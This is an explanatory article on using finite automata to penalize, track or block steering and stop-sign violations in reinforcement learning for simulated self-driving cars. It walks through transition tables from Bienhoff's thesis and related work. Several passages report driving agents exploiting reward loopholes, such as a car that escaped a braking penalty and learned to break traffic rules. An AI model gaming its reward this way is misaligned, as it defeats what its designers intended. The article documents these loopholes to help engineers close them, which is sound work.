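# Using automata to shape rewards and restrict actions in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

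## What a driving agent learns from, and what an automaton adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers train self-driving vehicles this way, mostly in simulators, because programmers cannot specify the right response to every traffic situation in advance. The usual reward depends on what happens at one moment, but some rules of careful driving concern a sequence of actions. For example, a single turn of the wheel cannot break the rule "Do not jerk the wheel left and right".

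A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed and usually small number of internal states, can recognize such a sequence as it happens. An engineer can run one alongside the agent during training to lower the reward when the agent breaks the rule, to show the agent how close it is to breaking the rule, or to block the action that would break it. Bienhoff (2020) tested this approach on a simulated car in *Formal Language Constraints in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Vehicles*, a master's thesis at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, and reported fewer collisions with an almost unchanged success rate.

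### The driving task as a decision process

Bienhoff's car drives in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban traffic. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator and the navigation task that Bienhoff adopted. The car must drive from a starting point in a town to a destination. A route planner gives the command to turn left, turn right or go straight as the car approaches and crosses an intersection, and to follow the lane everywhere else. The agent also receives the image from one forward-facing camera and measurements such as velocity, acceleration and position. An episode is one attempt at one route, and it ends when the car reaches the destination, collides or runs out of time. The time limit is how long the best route would take at 10 km/h. In the original task, the agent may ignore speed limits and traffic lights.

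At each time step the agent picks one of seven steering values (−1, −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, where −1 is a sharp left and 1 a sharp right) and one of seven pedal settings (full, half or quarter throttle, coasting, and quarter, half or full brake). That makes 49 combinations. Dosovitskiy and colleagues convert steps into driving time at ten frames per second. Their longer routes in the training town average 770 metres, and on a route of that length the agent has about 277 seconds, or some 2,800 decisions, before the timeout.

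The standard description of a problem like this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of four parts:

- S, the set of states. A state is a complete description of the car and the town at one instant.
- A, the set of actions, here the 49 combinations.
- P, the transition probabilities. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
- R, the reward function, which assigns a number to each step.

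The agent rarely observes the whole state. It receives a partial description called an observation. For example, a forward-facing camera doesn't show a van behind the car. A policy is the agent's method of choosing an action from what it observes. Bienhoff's policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for every action, and the program draws one action at random according to those probabilities. Training ran for 2 million steps, or a little over two days of driving at ten frames per second.

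The reward at each step is

r = −Δd + 0.18 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δl

where Δ stands for the change since the previous step, and

- d is the distance left to the destination in metres, so that getting closer earns reward;
- v is the speed of the car;
- c is the accumulated collision damage;
- l is the share of the car that lies outside its lane.

Suppose the car travels 0.5 metres towards its destination in one step, gains half a unit of speed, hits nothing, and drifts until a tenth of it is outside the lane. Taking l as a fraction, the reward is 0.5 + 0.09 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.39. If the car moves back into its lane on the next step, the last term adds 0.2 to that step's reward. Bienhoff notes that any collision makes the return of the whole episode significantly negative. Since the damage coefficient is very small, the simulator must count damage in large numbers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had used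 five terms, with separate deductions for the sidewalk and the opposite lane, where Bienhoff has one lane term.

The agent tries to maximize the return, the sum of all rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, three successive rewards of 0.5 add up to 0.5 + 0.495 + 0.490 = 1.485. A reward a hundred steps later, which is ten seconds of driving, keeps about 37% of its value, so the agent can accept a small loss now for a larger gain a few seconds ahead, such as slowing before a bend to avoid a crash.

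### A rule that this reward cannot express

None of the four reward terms contains the steering command, so a car that swings its wheel from side to side and still makes progress within its lane earns about as much reward as one that drives straight. Random exploration often produces this swinging. Three of the seven steering values point left and three point right, so an untrained policy that picks each value with equal probability will alternate between left and right at every step in about 7% of four-step stretches.

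The Markov property makes it hard to fix this with the obvious change, a fifth reward term for steering. Under this property, the next state depends only on the current state and action. Rewards in an ordinary MDP are restricted in the same way. The CARLA reward meets this restriction because it compares only two neighbouring states.

Two cars can arrive at the same spot with the same speed and the same camera image, even though one has just steered left, right, left and the other has driven straight for three steps. If both now steer right, a rule against steering left, right, left, right should penalize only the first car. But a reward computed only from the current observation and action must be the same for both cars, because its inputs are the same. It either penalizes the second car for an ordinary correction to the right or fails to enforce the rule on the first.

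A swerving car's acceleration indicates its last steering command to some degree. It is much less likely to indicate the exact order of the last four commands, and none of the inputs that Bienhoff names records that order.

The same difficulty arises in many tasks other than steering. *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) gives the examples of always closing a door after opening it and bringing coffee only after someone has asked for it. Researchers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". One reason *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) gives for using LTL is that LTL objectives often cannot be reduced to Markovian rewards.

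The solution is to add the relevant history to the state. For this rule, the state needs only the side of the last steering command and the number of commands in a row that have alternated, up to four. That gives nine cases, including "no steering yet". Storing the last three commands in full would give 7³ = 343 possible histories, and most of the distinctions among them are irrelevant to the rule. An automaton is a systematic way of storing just the nine cases.

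### A three-state automaton, run by hand

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is a finite set of states, and Σ is the alphabet, the set of symbols the automaton can read. The symbol it reads at a given time step is called a token. The transition function δ maps each pair of state and token to exactly one next state. The automaton starts in q₀, and F ⊆ Q is the set of accepting states.

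A shorter rule than the four-step one makes the mechanism easy to follow: do not steer right immediately after steering left. Three tokens suffice, l for any left command, r for any right command and n for driving straight. The states are q₀ (nothing to watch), q₁ (the last command was left) and q₂ (violation), and F contains only q₂. From every state, l leads to q₁ and n leads to q₀. The token r leads from q₁ to q₂, and from q₀ or q₂ to q₀. Eight steps of driving might then look like this:

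| Step | Steering value | Token | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | n | q₀ | q₀ |
| 2 | −0.25 | l | q₀ | q₁ |
| 3 | −0.5 | l | q₁ | q₁ |
| 4 | 0.25 | r | q₁ | q₂ (violation) |
| 5 | 0 | n | q₂ | q₀ |
| 6 | −0.25 | l | q₀ | q₁ |
| 7 | 0 | n | q₁ | q₀ |
| 8 | 0.5 | r | q₀ | q₀ |

The car steers right at steps 4 and 8. Only the turn at step 4 breaks the rule, even though the turn at step 8 is sharper, because the states before the two turns differ. Each step takes one table lookup.

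The meaning of "accepting" varies between papers. In the driving work, an accepting state means that the agent has broken the rule, because the automaton recognizes the forbidden sequences. In *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2017), Camacho, Chen and colleagues work by hand through a three-state automaton for the instruction to take medication only after lunch. Its accepting state marks success and earns a reward of 100. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues use F for the safe states, which a system must never leave. Anyone who copies an automaton from one paper into another's code should first check which meaning applies.

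### Three places where the automaton can act

An automaton on its own only classifies sequences. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) developed a framework for attaching one to a learning agent, which Bienhoff used. They start from the constrained MDP, an older extension of the MDP in which every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximize its return while keeping the total cost under a limit. They then define each constraint as a set of prohibited trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and use an automaton to compute the cost.

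The translation function first turns the car's situation and action into a token. In the example, it maps both −0.25 and −0.5 to l and ignores the camera image. This keeps the automaton small, because it never has to handle pixels or metres. The recognizer then takes the token and determines whether the sequence so far belongs to the forbidden language. Quint and colleagues use a DFA for this and note that richer machines, such as pushdown automata, would also work. The recognizer moves to its next state, keeps it for the following step, and returns to q₀ at the start of each episode.

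What happens next depends on which connections the engineer has switched on. In step 4 of the table, for example, the recognizer is in q₁ and the car is about to steer right.

In state augmentation, the agent's observation includes the recognizer's state along with the camera image and the measurements. The two cars that previously looked identical to the agent now differ in one input, and the policy can learn to avoid steering right when the recognizer is in q₁.

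The program can subtract a penalty from the reward when the recognizer reaches an accepting state. Adding terms to the environment's reward is called reward shaping. Quint and colleagues write the new reward as r − λc, where r is the environment's reward, c is the cost of the automaton's current state and λ scales that cost. If a violation has a cost of 1 and λ is 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes −0.5. Bienhoff writes the penalty size as r_C and tries values from 0.1 to 10.

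The program can prevent the violation by restricting which actions are allowed. Before it carries out the agent's choice, it checks which state the recognizer would reach. The token r would lead to q₂, so the program rejects the right turn and takes the agent's next best action that avoids q₂, such as driving straight.

A rule that works through the reward is a soft constraint. The agent can still break it, and will if doing so earns more reward overall. A rule that limits the available actions is a hard constraint, which the agent cannot break. A penalty applies only during training, leaving the agent with whatever behavior it learned, whereas a program can keep blocking actions on the road. All three of Bienhoff's constraints are soft.

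A hard constraint can guarantee that a rule is kept only if every state has a permitted action. Steering rules meet this condition because the car can always go straight, but rules against collisions may not. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff. It has to brake long before the edge, and a program that looks only one step ahead will reach the edge with no permitted action left. Blocking actions early enough requires a model of how the car and its surroundings move. A penalty doesn't require such a model, which is a reason to use one even for a safety rule.

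### Where the idea came from

The idea of rewarding behaviour over time predates deep learning. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) assigned values to formulas of a temporal logic. They observed that an ordinary MDP can represent such rewards if its states contain enough history, but that designing those states by hand is hard. They gave an algorithm that constructs the enlarged MDP automatically.

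Camacho, Chen and colleagues used automata for this construction in *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (2017). They translated each formula into a DFA, added the DFA's state to the state of the MDP, attached the reward to the accepting states, and gave the result to a standard planner. They also added a term that reflects how far the automaton is from acceptance, because a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may otherwise never find the reward. On the two largest problems in a puzzle about taking university courses in the right order, five planner configurations earned the reward in at most 2 of 30 runs without the term and at least 29 of 30 with it. The planners used a known model of the environment, and the automata described behaviour that the designers wanted.

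Quint and colleagues credit this earlier work and apply its construction to prohibitions and to agents that have to learn. A version of their paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2019. The 2020 revision tests the framework on Atari games, simulated robot bodies, and Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which small robots have to avoid hazards. One of its rules forbids "dithering", which in one dimension means moving left, right, left, right or the reverse. That same year, Bienhoff, a co-author of one version of the paper, applied the framework in CARLA, with two constraints for turns at intersections and one against dithering in the lane.

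Bienhoff describes the thesis as "the first to add a formal framework to a self-driving environment". Read broadly, that claim is too strong. Alshiekh and colleagues had published a formal method for blocking unsafe actions three years earlier, and they illustrate it with a path planner for autonomous vehicles that must stay in the correct lane, stop at red lights and keep to the speed limit. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a simulated vehicle on a road network with priority roads, using an automaton that outputs rewards. Bienhoff also acknowledges earlier informal methods. Liang and co-authors trained a CARLA agent in 2018 with a constant reward deduction for steering the wrong way, and Hu and co-authors masked unsafe accelerations in a merging task in 2019. Bienhoff has a stronger claim to novelty in using interchangeable automata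 to penalize a camera-based agent as it learns to drive in a realistic simulator, a combination not clearly present in any of these earlier examples.

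## Writing a driving rule as tokens and an automaton

An engineer who writes a driving rule as an automaton must choose the failure to prevent, decide which facts the tokens must carry, draw the states, and mark those that count as violations. Before any training, the engineer should run hand-written token sequences through the finished transition table to check that it forbids the intended behaviour. Bienhoff wrote three rules for the CARLA car, Strict Turn (two states), Loose Turn (five) and Dithering (nine), all small enough to check on paper. One of the printed tables contains an error that would penalize a harmless manoeuvre.

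### Starting from a failure

Bienhoff saw that the baseline agent, which trained without constraints, often left the roadway while turning at intersections, and that a collision often followed. Strict Turn therefore forbids any steering to the right while the route planner's command is to turn left, and any steering to the left while the command is to turn right. Loose Turn addresses a flaw in Strict Turn, which treats a small correction to stay in the lane exactly like a sharp turn the wrong way. Dithering addresses a problem with the action set. The car spends most of an episode in its lane, and the 49 actions let the agent jerk the wheel left and right several times a second.

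A rule seldom matches the failure exactly, so it helps to write down the mismatches at this stage. A car can leave the road in a left turn because it steers left too late, too little or too hard. Under Strict Turn, a car that drives straight on into a wall commits no violation, since it never steers right, so only the environment's own reward can discourage this failure. A car that turns left too hard does commit a violation if it then steers right to correct itself. Bienhoff regards this as useful later in training, because it discourages the oversteering that makes a correction necessary.

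### Choosing the tokens

The translation function should preserve every difference that matters to the rule and drop the others. Strict Turn depends on the navigation command and the side the car steers toward, but not on the pedals or how far the wheel turns. The translation function therefore reduces the 196 combinations of four commands and 49 actions to two tokens. Loose Turn also depends on the size of a wrong turn, so it has five tokens. Dithering needs all seven steering values but not the command.

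A rule can apply in more situations when its translation function leaves out a fact. Bienhoff describes Dithering as a rule for driving within the lane, but its translation function uses only the steering value, so the rule also applies at intersections. To confine it to the lane, an engineer could make the function output the token for "straight" whenever the command is anything other than to follow the lane.

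The program has exact values for all of these facts, because the planner issues the command and the agent chooses the steering. Rules about other objects need measurements and thresholds. Quint and colleagues wrote such a rule for Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Their translation function finds the ball and the paddle by image processing. It outputs L if the paddle is more than 10 pixels too far to the left and the player did not move right, R for the mirror case, and zero otherwise. Three L tokens or three R tokens in a row are a violation. When the program blocked violating actions, the 10-pixel limit was too strict for good performance.

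Newer work often uses reward machines, which are automata that output a reward on each transition. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines the input at each step as the set of propositions (statements that are either true or false) that are true at that moment. Ten propositions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs, so designers label each transition with a formula instead of listing every combination.

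*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) defines a car in highway-env, a minimalist driving simulator, as "in front and too close" if its x and y positions are both below 0.1. A formula like this should be tested separately. If y is a signed sideways distance, a car several lanes away on the negative side also has a y below 0.1, so the formula would need the absolute value of y.

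A fixed threshold may also be wrong at most speeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward machine with a safe distance, the gap at which a car can still avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. The paper calculates stopping distance as v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. With a = 8 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 15 m/s and 56 metres from 30 m/s.

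Yan and colleagues also train in CARLA, and they read the positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles directly from the simulator. A real car has to estimate them from its sensors. A wrong estimate can produce a wrong token, which may leave the automaton in the wrong state for several steps.

The automaton, rather than the translation function, should store history. Quint and colleagues point out that if the translation function has its own memory, the agent's observation must also include that memory, or the problem loses the Markov property.

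### Strict Turn and the test for needing an automaton

The translation function for Strict Turn outputs 1 for steering against the command and 0 for everything else.

| Navigation command | Steering value | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | −1, −0.5, −0.25 | 1 |
| Turn right | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0 |
| Turn left | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 1 |
| Turn left | −1, −0.5, −0.25, 0 | 0 |
| Go straight or follow lane | Any | 0 |

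The DFA has a start state, q₀, and a violation state, q₁.

| State | Token 0 | Token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | q₀ | q₁ |
| q₁ (violation) | q₀ | q₁ |

Suppose the command is to turn left and the agent chooses the steering values 0.25, 0, −0.5, −0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The tokens are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the states after each step are q₁, q₀, q₀, q₀, q₁, q₁. The agent violates the rule three times, once for each step on which the car steers right.

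The two rows of the transition table are identical, so the next state depends only on the current token and the automaton has no useful memory. Removing the automaton and subtracting the penalty whenever the token is 1 would give the agent the same rewards. Since the token depends only on the current command and steering value, the penalty is an ordinary reward term, much like the one Liang and co-authors used.

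A rule needs an automaton or some other form of memory if two histories can end with the same token but the last step breaks the rule in only one of them. If no such pair exists, a reward term is simpler and does the same job. The three-state rule against steering right immediately after steering left has such a pair (left then right, and straight then right), but Strict Turn has none.

In some of the thesis's configurations, Strict Turn reduced collisions more than either of the other rules did. By this test, that result is evidence for penalizing wrong-way steering, but it can't show that remembering a sequence helps.

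### Loose Turn

Loose Turn is meant to penalize a sharp wrong turn at once and a slight wrong turn only if it continues. Its tokens record how far the car steers against the command, with negative numbers for wrong turns to the left.

| Navigation command | Steering value | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | −1 or −0.5 | −2 |
| Turn right | −0.25 | −1 |
| Turn right | 0 or any right value | 0 |
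| Turn left | 0.25 | 1 |
| Turn left | 0.5 or 1 | 2 |
| Turn left | 0 or any left value | 0 |
| Go straight or follow lane | Any | 0 |

The automaton starts in state 0, and states −2 and 2 are violations. States −1 and 1 record one slight wrong turn.

| State | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (violation) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (start) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
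| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (violation) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This rule needs an automaton because the effect of a token depends on earlier steps. During a left turn, the first token for a slight right turn leads to state 1, which is harmless, but the same token on the next step leads to state 2. Some entries describe events that should never happen. For example, a positive token directly after a negative one would require the command to switch from "turn right" to "turn left" between two steps, and Bienhoff notes that the car always receives other commands in between.

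The rows for the violation states contain only zeros, so whatever the agent does, the automaton returns to the start one step after a violation. For example, if a car keeps steering right when the command is to turn left, the automaton returns to the start after each violation.

| Step | State, sharp right throughout | State, slight right throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (violation) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 (violation) |
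| 3 | 2 (violation) | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 (violation) | 2 (violation) |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Under Loose Turn, the agent receives a penalty on every second step of sharp wrong steering and every third step of slight wrong steering. Under Strict Turn, it receives one on every step in both cases. Three seconds of continuous wrong steering (30 steps) therefore produce 30 violations under Strict Turn, but under Loose Turn only 15 if the steering is sharp and 10 if it is slight. This matters when comparing the two rules, because the same penalty per violation adds up to only a half or a third as much under Loose Turn.

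Bienhoff states the reset but does not discuss this consequence. The rule as worded makes a sharp wrong turn a violation, yet the automaton ignores every other one in a continuous series. To remove the reset, an engineer could replace the row for state 2 with the row for state 1, and the row for −2 with the row for −1. Continuous sharp steering would then be a violation on every step, and continuous slight steering would be one on every step from the second.

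In another hand-written sequence, the agent alternates between steering slightly the wrong way and steering straight. The tokens and the states are both 1, 0, 1, 0, so the car drifts the wrong way through the intersection without ever committing a violation. Loose Turn exists to tolerate small corrections, so whether this drift is acceptable depends on what the engineer wants.

The table is also larger than necessary. States −2 and 2 are both violations and have identical rows, so one state could replace them. If the translation function output 0 for no wrong turn, 1 for a slight one and 2 for a sharp one, three states would be enough: clear, one slight wrong turn, and violation. The agent would lose no information, because it already observes the command.

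*ARM-FM* (2025) gives an automated critic a checklist for reviewing reward machines in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The first item is to use as few states and transitions as possible. Another item forbids transitions that depend on raw actions, but this restriction does not apply to these driving rules because they are about steering actions.

### Dithering

For Dithering, the translation function numbers the seven steering values from left to right.

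| Steering value | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Bienhoff wanted two things to count as violations. One is a single swing from one side to the other across four or more points, such as from moderate right (2) to moderate left (−2). The other is a series of smaller swings in a row. One formula covers both:

- If the state is 0, the token is 0, or the two have the same sign, the next state equals the token.
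- If the state and the token have opposite signs, the next state is the token minus the state, limited to the range from −4 to 4.

The automaton starts in state 0, and states −4 and 4 are violations. The formula gives the table below, which differs from the printed table in one entry.

| State | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (violation) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
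| −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 (printed as 4) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 (start) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | −4 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 (violation) | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Even the smallest steering commands lead to a violation if they alternate slight right, slight left, slight right, slight left. The first command moves the automaton from state 0 to state 1. The second has token −1, and because the signs differ, the next state is −1 − 1 = −2. The third gives 1 − (−2) = 3, and the fourth gives −1 − 3 = −4, a violation. Each change of side increases the distance from 0, even though the wheel never moves more than slightly. Five sequences show the main cases.

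| Commands | Tokens | States | First violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight right, slight left, slight right, slight left | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −2, 3, −4 | Fourth command |
| Slight right, moderate left, slight right | 1, −2, 1 | 1, −3, 4 | Third command |
| Sharp right, slight left | 3, −1 | 3, −4 | Second command |
| Slight right, slight left, slight left | 1, −1, −1 | 1, −2, −1 | None |
| Sharp right, straight, sharp left, straight | 3, 0, −3, 0 | 3, 0, −3, 0 | None |

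After a dithering violation, switching direction again on the next step is another violation. From state −4, a command to the right leads to state 4, and a command to the left then leads back to −4. A car that alternates slight right and slight left for 30 steps therefore commits 27 violations, one at every step from step 4 on. The agent can stop the penalties at once by steering straight or to the same side again.

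The last sequence in the table shows a loophole. The wheel swings from full right to full left within two steps, which is the kind of driving the rule is meant to prevent, but the straight command in between resets the automaton to state 0. The agent could discover this during training. One fix is to have a straight command move the state only one step towards 0. After sharp right and straight, the automaton would then be in state 2, and sharp left would give −3 − 2 = −5, limited to −4, which is a violation.

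### Errors that a check on paper can catch

The formula treats left and right alike, so reversing the signs of both the state and the token should reverse the sign of the next state. One pair among the 63 entries in Bienhoff's printed table breaks this symmetry. Token 1 leads from state 2 to state 1, but token −1 leads from state −2 to state 4.

That entry would penalize the agent for easing off a left turn. Suppose the car steers moderately left once and then holds a slight left for three steps. The tokens are −2, −1, −1, −1, and the printed table gives the states −2, 4, −4, −1, with two violations. The second occurs because state 4 stands for a car that has just swung to the right, so the next slight left counts as another swing. The same manoeuvre to the right gives 2, 1, 1, 1 and no violation. State −2 can also arise from a slight right followed by a slight left, so the agent would be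 penalized for holding a small correction to the left.

The text around the table contains a separate error. To illustrate the formula, Bienhoff subtracts token 2 from state −3, gets −5, and arrives at state −4. The formula as stated in words subtracts the state from the token, which gives 2 − (−3) = 5 and state 4, in agreement with the table. Both states are violations, so the penalty on that step is the same, but the sign affects later steps. A programmer who always subtracted in the wrong order would get the states 1, 2, 3, 4 for one slight right followed by three slight lefts. A steady left turn would become a violation at the fourth command and remain one until the agent steered straight or right.

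The thesis does not show whether the training code contained either error. If the program calculated the next state with the correct formula, the wrong table entry had no effect. If it used the printed table, the agent trained under a rule that penalized some left turns more than right turns, and the Dithering results apply to that rule.

A symmetry check can't catch an error that appears on both sides, so the engineer also needs test sequences with known answers. Missing transitions are a common source of such errors. Quint and colleagues draw only some of the transitions of their left-right-left-right rule and let all the others return to the start. This convention requires care, because an automaton that returned to the start at the second left of the sequence left, left, right, left, right would miss the forbidden pattern at the end. The second left begins that pattern, so it should leave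 the automaton in the state for "one left so far".

### Letting a program search for the errors

Hand-written sequences cover only the cases that someone thinks of. An automaton has finitely many states, so a program can cover all of them.

*MoveMo* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, 2018) writes the reward for a driving agent in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, as six automata with 21 states in total. One automaton tracks the car's position across the road, with states for the centre, the edge, and off the road on either side. Another distinguishes straights from curves, with a target speed of 100 km/h on straights and a lower one in curves. Each state has its own reward function, and the agent receives a single number that combines the rewards from all the automata.

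Mallozzi and colleagues built these automata in UPPAAL, a model checker, which is a program that searches a model's reachable states for any that break a stated property. To keep the search finite, they gave each input, such as speed or track position, a range and a step size. One property was that the speed reward must be negative when the car is on a straight road and more than 10 km/h below the target speed. When a property fails, UPPAAL produces a counterexample that the designer can use to see where the reward goes wrong. They report that these checks helped them fix mistakes in the reward functions before training, but they do not describe the individual bugs.

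Their software then automatically converts the checked model into a monitor, a program that runs beside the agent and supplies the rewards. The training code therefore comes from the same automaton that the designer verified, which addresses the uncertainty about the Dithering table.

A model checker can only test the property the designer wrote, which may be wrong. A second example in *MoveMo* is meant to guarantee a positive total reward when the car is undamaged, in the centre of a straight road, and close to its target speed. The printed conditions include both a speed error below 10 and a speed more than 10 km/h below the target. If both refer to the same gap, no state can satisfy both, and the property holds whatever the reward is. The designer can catch this by using the model checker to test whether any reachable state meets all the conditions.

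Mallozzi and colleagues compared their reward with a one-line formula from an existing TORCS implementation. In each of 100 runs, the agent had to learn to drive and complete 20 laps.

| Average over 100 runs | Formula, no opponents | Automata, no opponents | Formula, with opponents | Automata, with opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes needed | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1312.7 | 925.7 |
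| Share of time in centre of road | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Share of time stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

The agent learned faster with the automata, but it was stuck more often when other cars were on the track. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of checking the automata, because they also contained more knowledge about driving than the formula, including a target speed and a penalty for standing still, and the experiment did not include a version with the bugs left in.

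A program can also compare two automata for the same rule by feeding both the same tokens and looking for a sequence that leaves only one in a violation state. Two versions of Dithering have at most 9 × 9 = 81 pairs of states, with seven tokens to try from each. This comparison shows that the printed table and the formula can disagree after as few as two commands, moderate left followed by slight left.

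*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to rules that language models translate from English. Several models each write a temporal-logic formula for the same text, and the system compiles every formula into a DFA. It then finds sequences that some DFAs accept and others reject, checks those sequences against the English text, and prompts the models to revise their formulas.

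Part of the evaluation uses the Virginia driving code, whose entries average 273 words. Before any revision, the outputs of four generators matched in meaning for only 25.0% of the entries, compared with 86.7% on an existing benchmark whose entries average nine words. A short rule such as "Do not jerk the wheel left and right" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether two jerks are acceptable if the car steers straight for a moment between them.

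After revision, the formulas for 89 of the 106 laws that Saha and colleagues reviewed met a necessary condition for correctness. The formulas for the other 17 laws are therefore wrong, and some of the 89 may be wrong too.

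## Rules that depend on what happened earlier

A car may drive past a stop sign only if it has already stopped there, so a program that checks this rule must remember whether the car stopped. An engineer can write the automaton for such a rule by hand, compile it from a temporal logic formula, infer it from driving data or generate it with a language model, and each method tends to produce different errors. To reward the car for completing steps in the right order, an engineer can use a reward machine instead.

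### A stop-sign automaton by hand

Suppose the translation function receives the car's speed and its distance to the next stop line. At each step it outputs one of four tokens:

- a (approaching): the car is between 30 and 2 metres before the line.
- m (at the line, moving): the car is within the last 2 metres, at 0.1 m/s or more.
- s (at the line, stopped): the car is within the last 2 metres, below 0.1 m/s.
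- p (past the line): the car is anywhere else, including on roads with no stop sign ahead.

The automaton needs a start state q₀, in which the car does not have to stop; a state q₁, in which it still has to stop; and a violation state q₂.

| State | a | m | s | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (start) | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ | q₀ |
| q₁ (stop due) | q₁ | q₁ | q₀ | q₂ |
| q₂ (violation) | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ | q₀ |

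One car stops at the line and another rolls over it at 0.8 m/s, which is slower than walking. The table leaves out repeated tokens.

| Moment | Stopping car | State | Rolling car | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m before the line | a | q₁ | a | q₁ |
| 1.5 m before the line | m | q₁ | m | q₁ |
| 1 m before the line | s | q₀ | m | q₁ |
| 0.5 m before the line | m | q₀ | m | q₁ |
| Just past the line | p | q₀ | p | q₂ (violation) |
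| Further on | p | q₀ | p | q₀ |

Both cars produce m and then p as they cross, but only the rolling car breaks the rule. Unlike Strict Turn, this rule therefore can't be checked without a memory of earlier events.

A car that stops 5 metres early behind another car must stop again at the line, because its token is still a. A single time step below 0.1 m/s counts as a full stop, even though it lasts only a tenth of a second. Measurement errors can also cause false violations. If the position estimate jumps back to 2.5 metres after a legal stop, the automaton reads a, requires another stop, and counts the crossing as a violation. A separate "stop made" state that the automaton leaves only on p would prevent this.

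Penalizing how a car approaches a stop, instead of whether it crosses without stopping, can teach it the wrong behavior. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a reward that penalized a simulated car for failing to brake within fixed distances of red lights and pedestrian crossings. The car stopped too early. With shorter distances, it escaped the penalty and learned to break the rules. The designers then added a virtual leader, an imaginary vehicle that the car has to stop behind. The stop-sign automaton also uses distance thresholds, but it penalizes crossing the line without a stop, so a car can't avoid the penalty by stopping early.

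### The same rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is a version of temporal logic for sequences that end, as driving episodes do. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), it has operators that refer to later steps:

- X φ: there is a next step, and φ holds there.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step of the episode.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step of the episode.
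- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that.
- φ W ψ: the same as φ U ψ, except that ψ may never occur if φ holds to the end.

The stop-sign rule is G(a → (¬p W s)), which means that whenever the car is approaching a line, it does not pass the line until it has stopped there. With U (until) instead of W (weak until), an episode that timed out during an approach would count as a violation because the car never stopped.

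A program can turn the formula into a DFA by working out, after each token, what the rest of the episode must satisfy. At the start, this requirement is the formula itself. The tokens m, s and p leave it unchanged, while a adds the obligation ¬p W s. From then on, a and m change nothing, s fulfils the obligation, and p makes the formula false. The three resulting states correspond to q₀, q₁ and q₂.

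Unlike the handwritten DFA, the compiled one stays in its violation state until the episode ends, because once the formula is false, no later token can make it true. If the training program subtracts a penalty at every step in that state, a car that runs a stop sign with 500 steps left receives 500 penalties. If it subtracts one only on entry, the car can run every later sign without another penalty. The engineer can avoid both problems by adding transitions out of the violation state, as in the handwritten table. A standard compiler also marks the states in which the formula is true as accepting, so the engineer has to swap the accepting and non-accepting states to get a violation detector.

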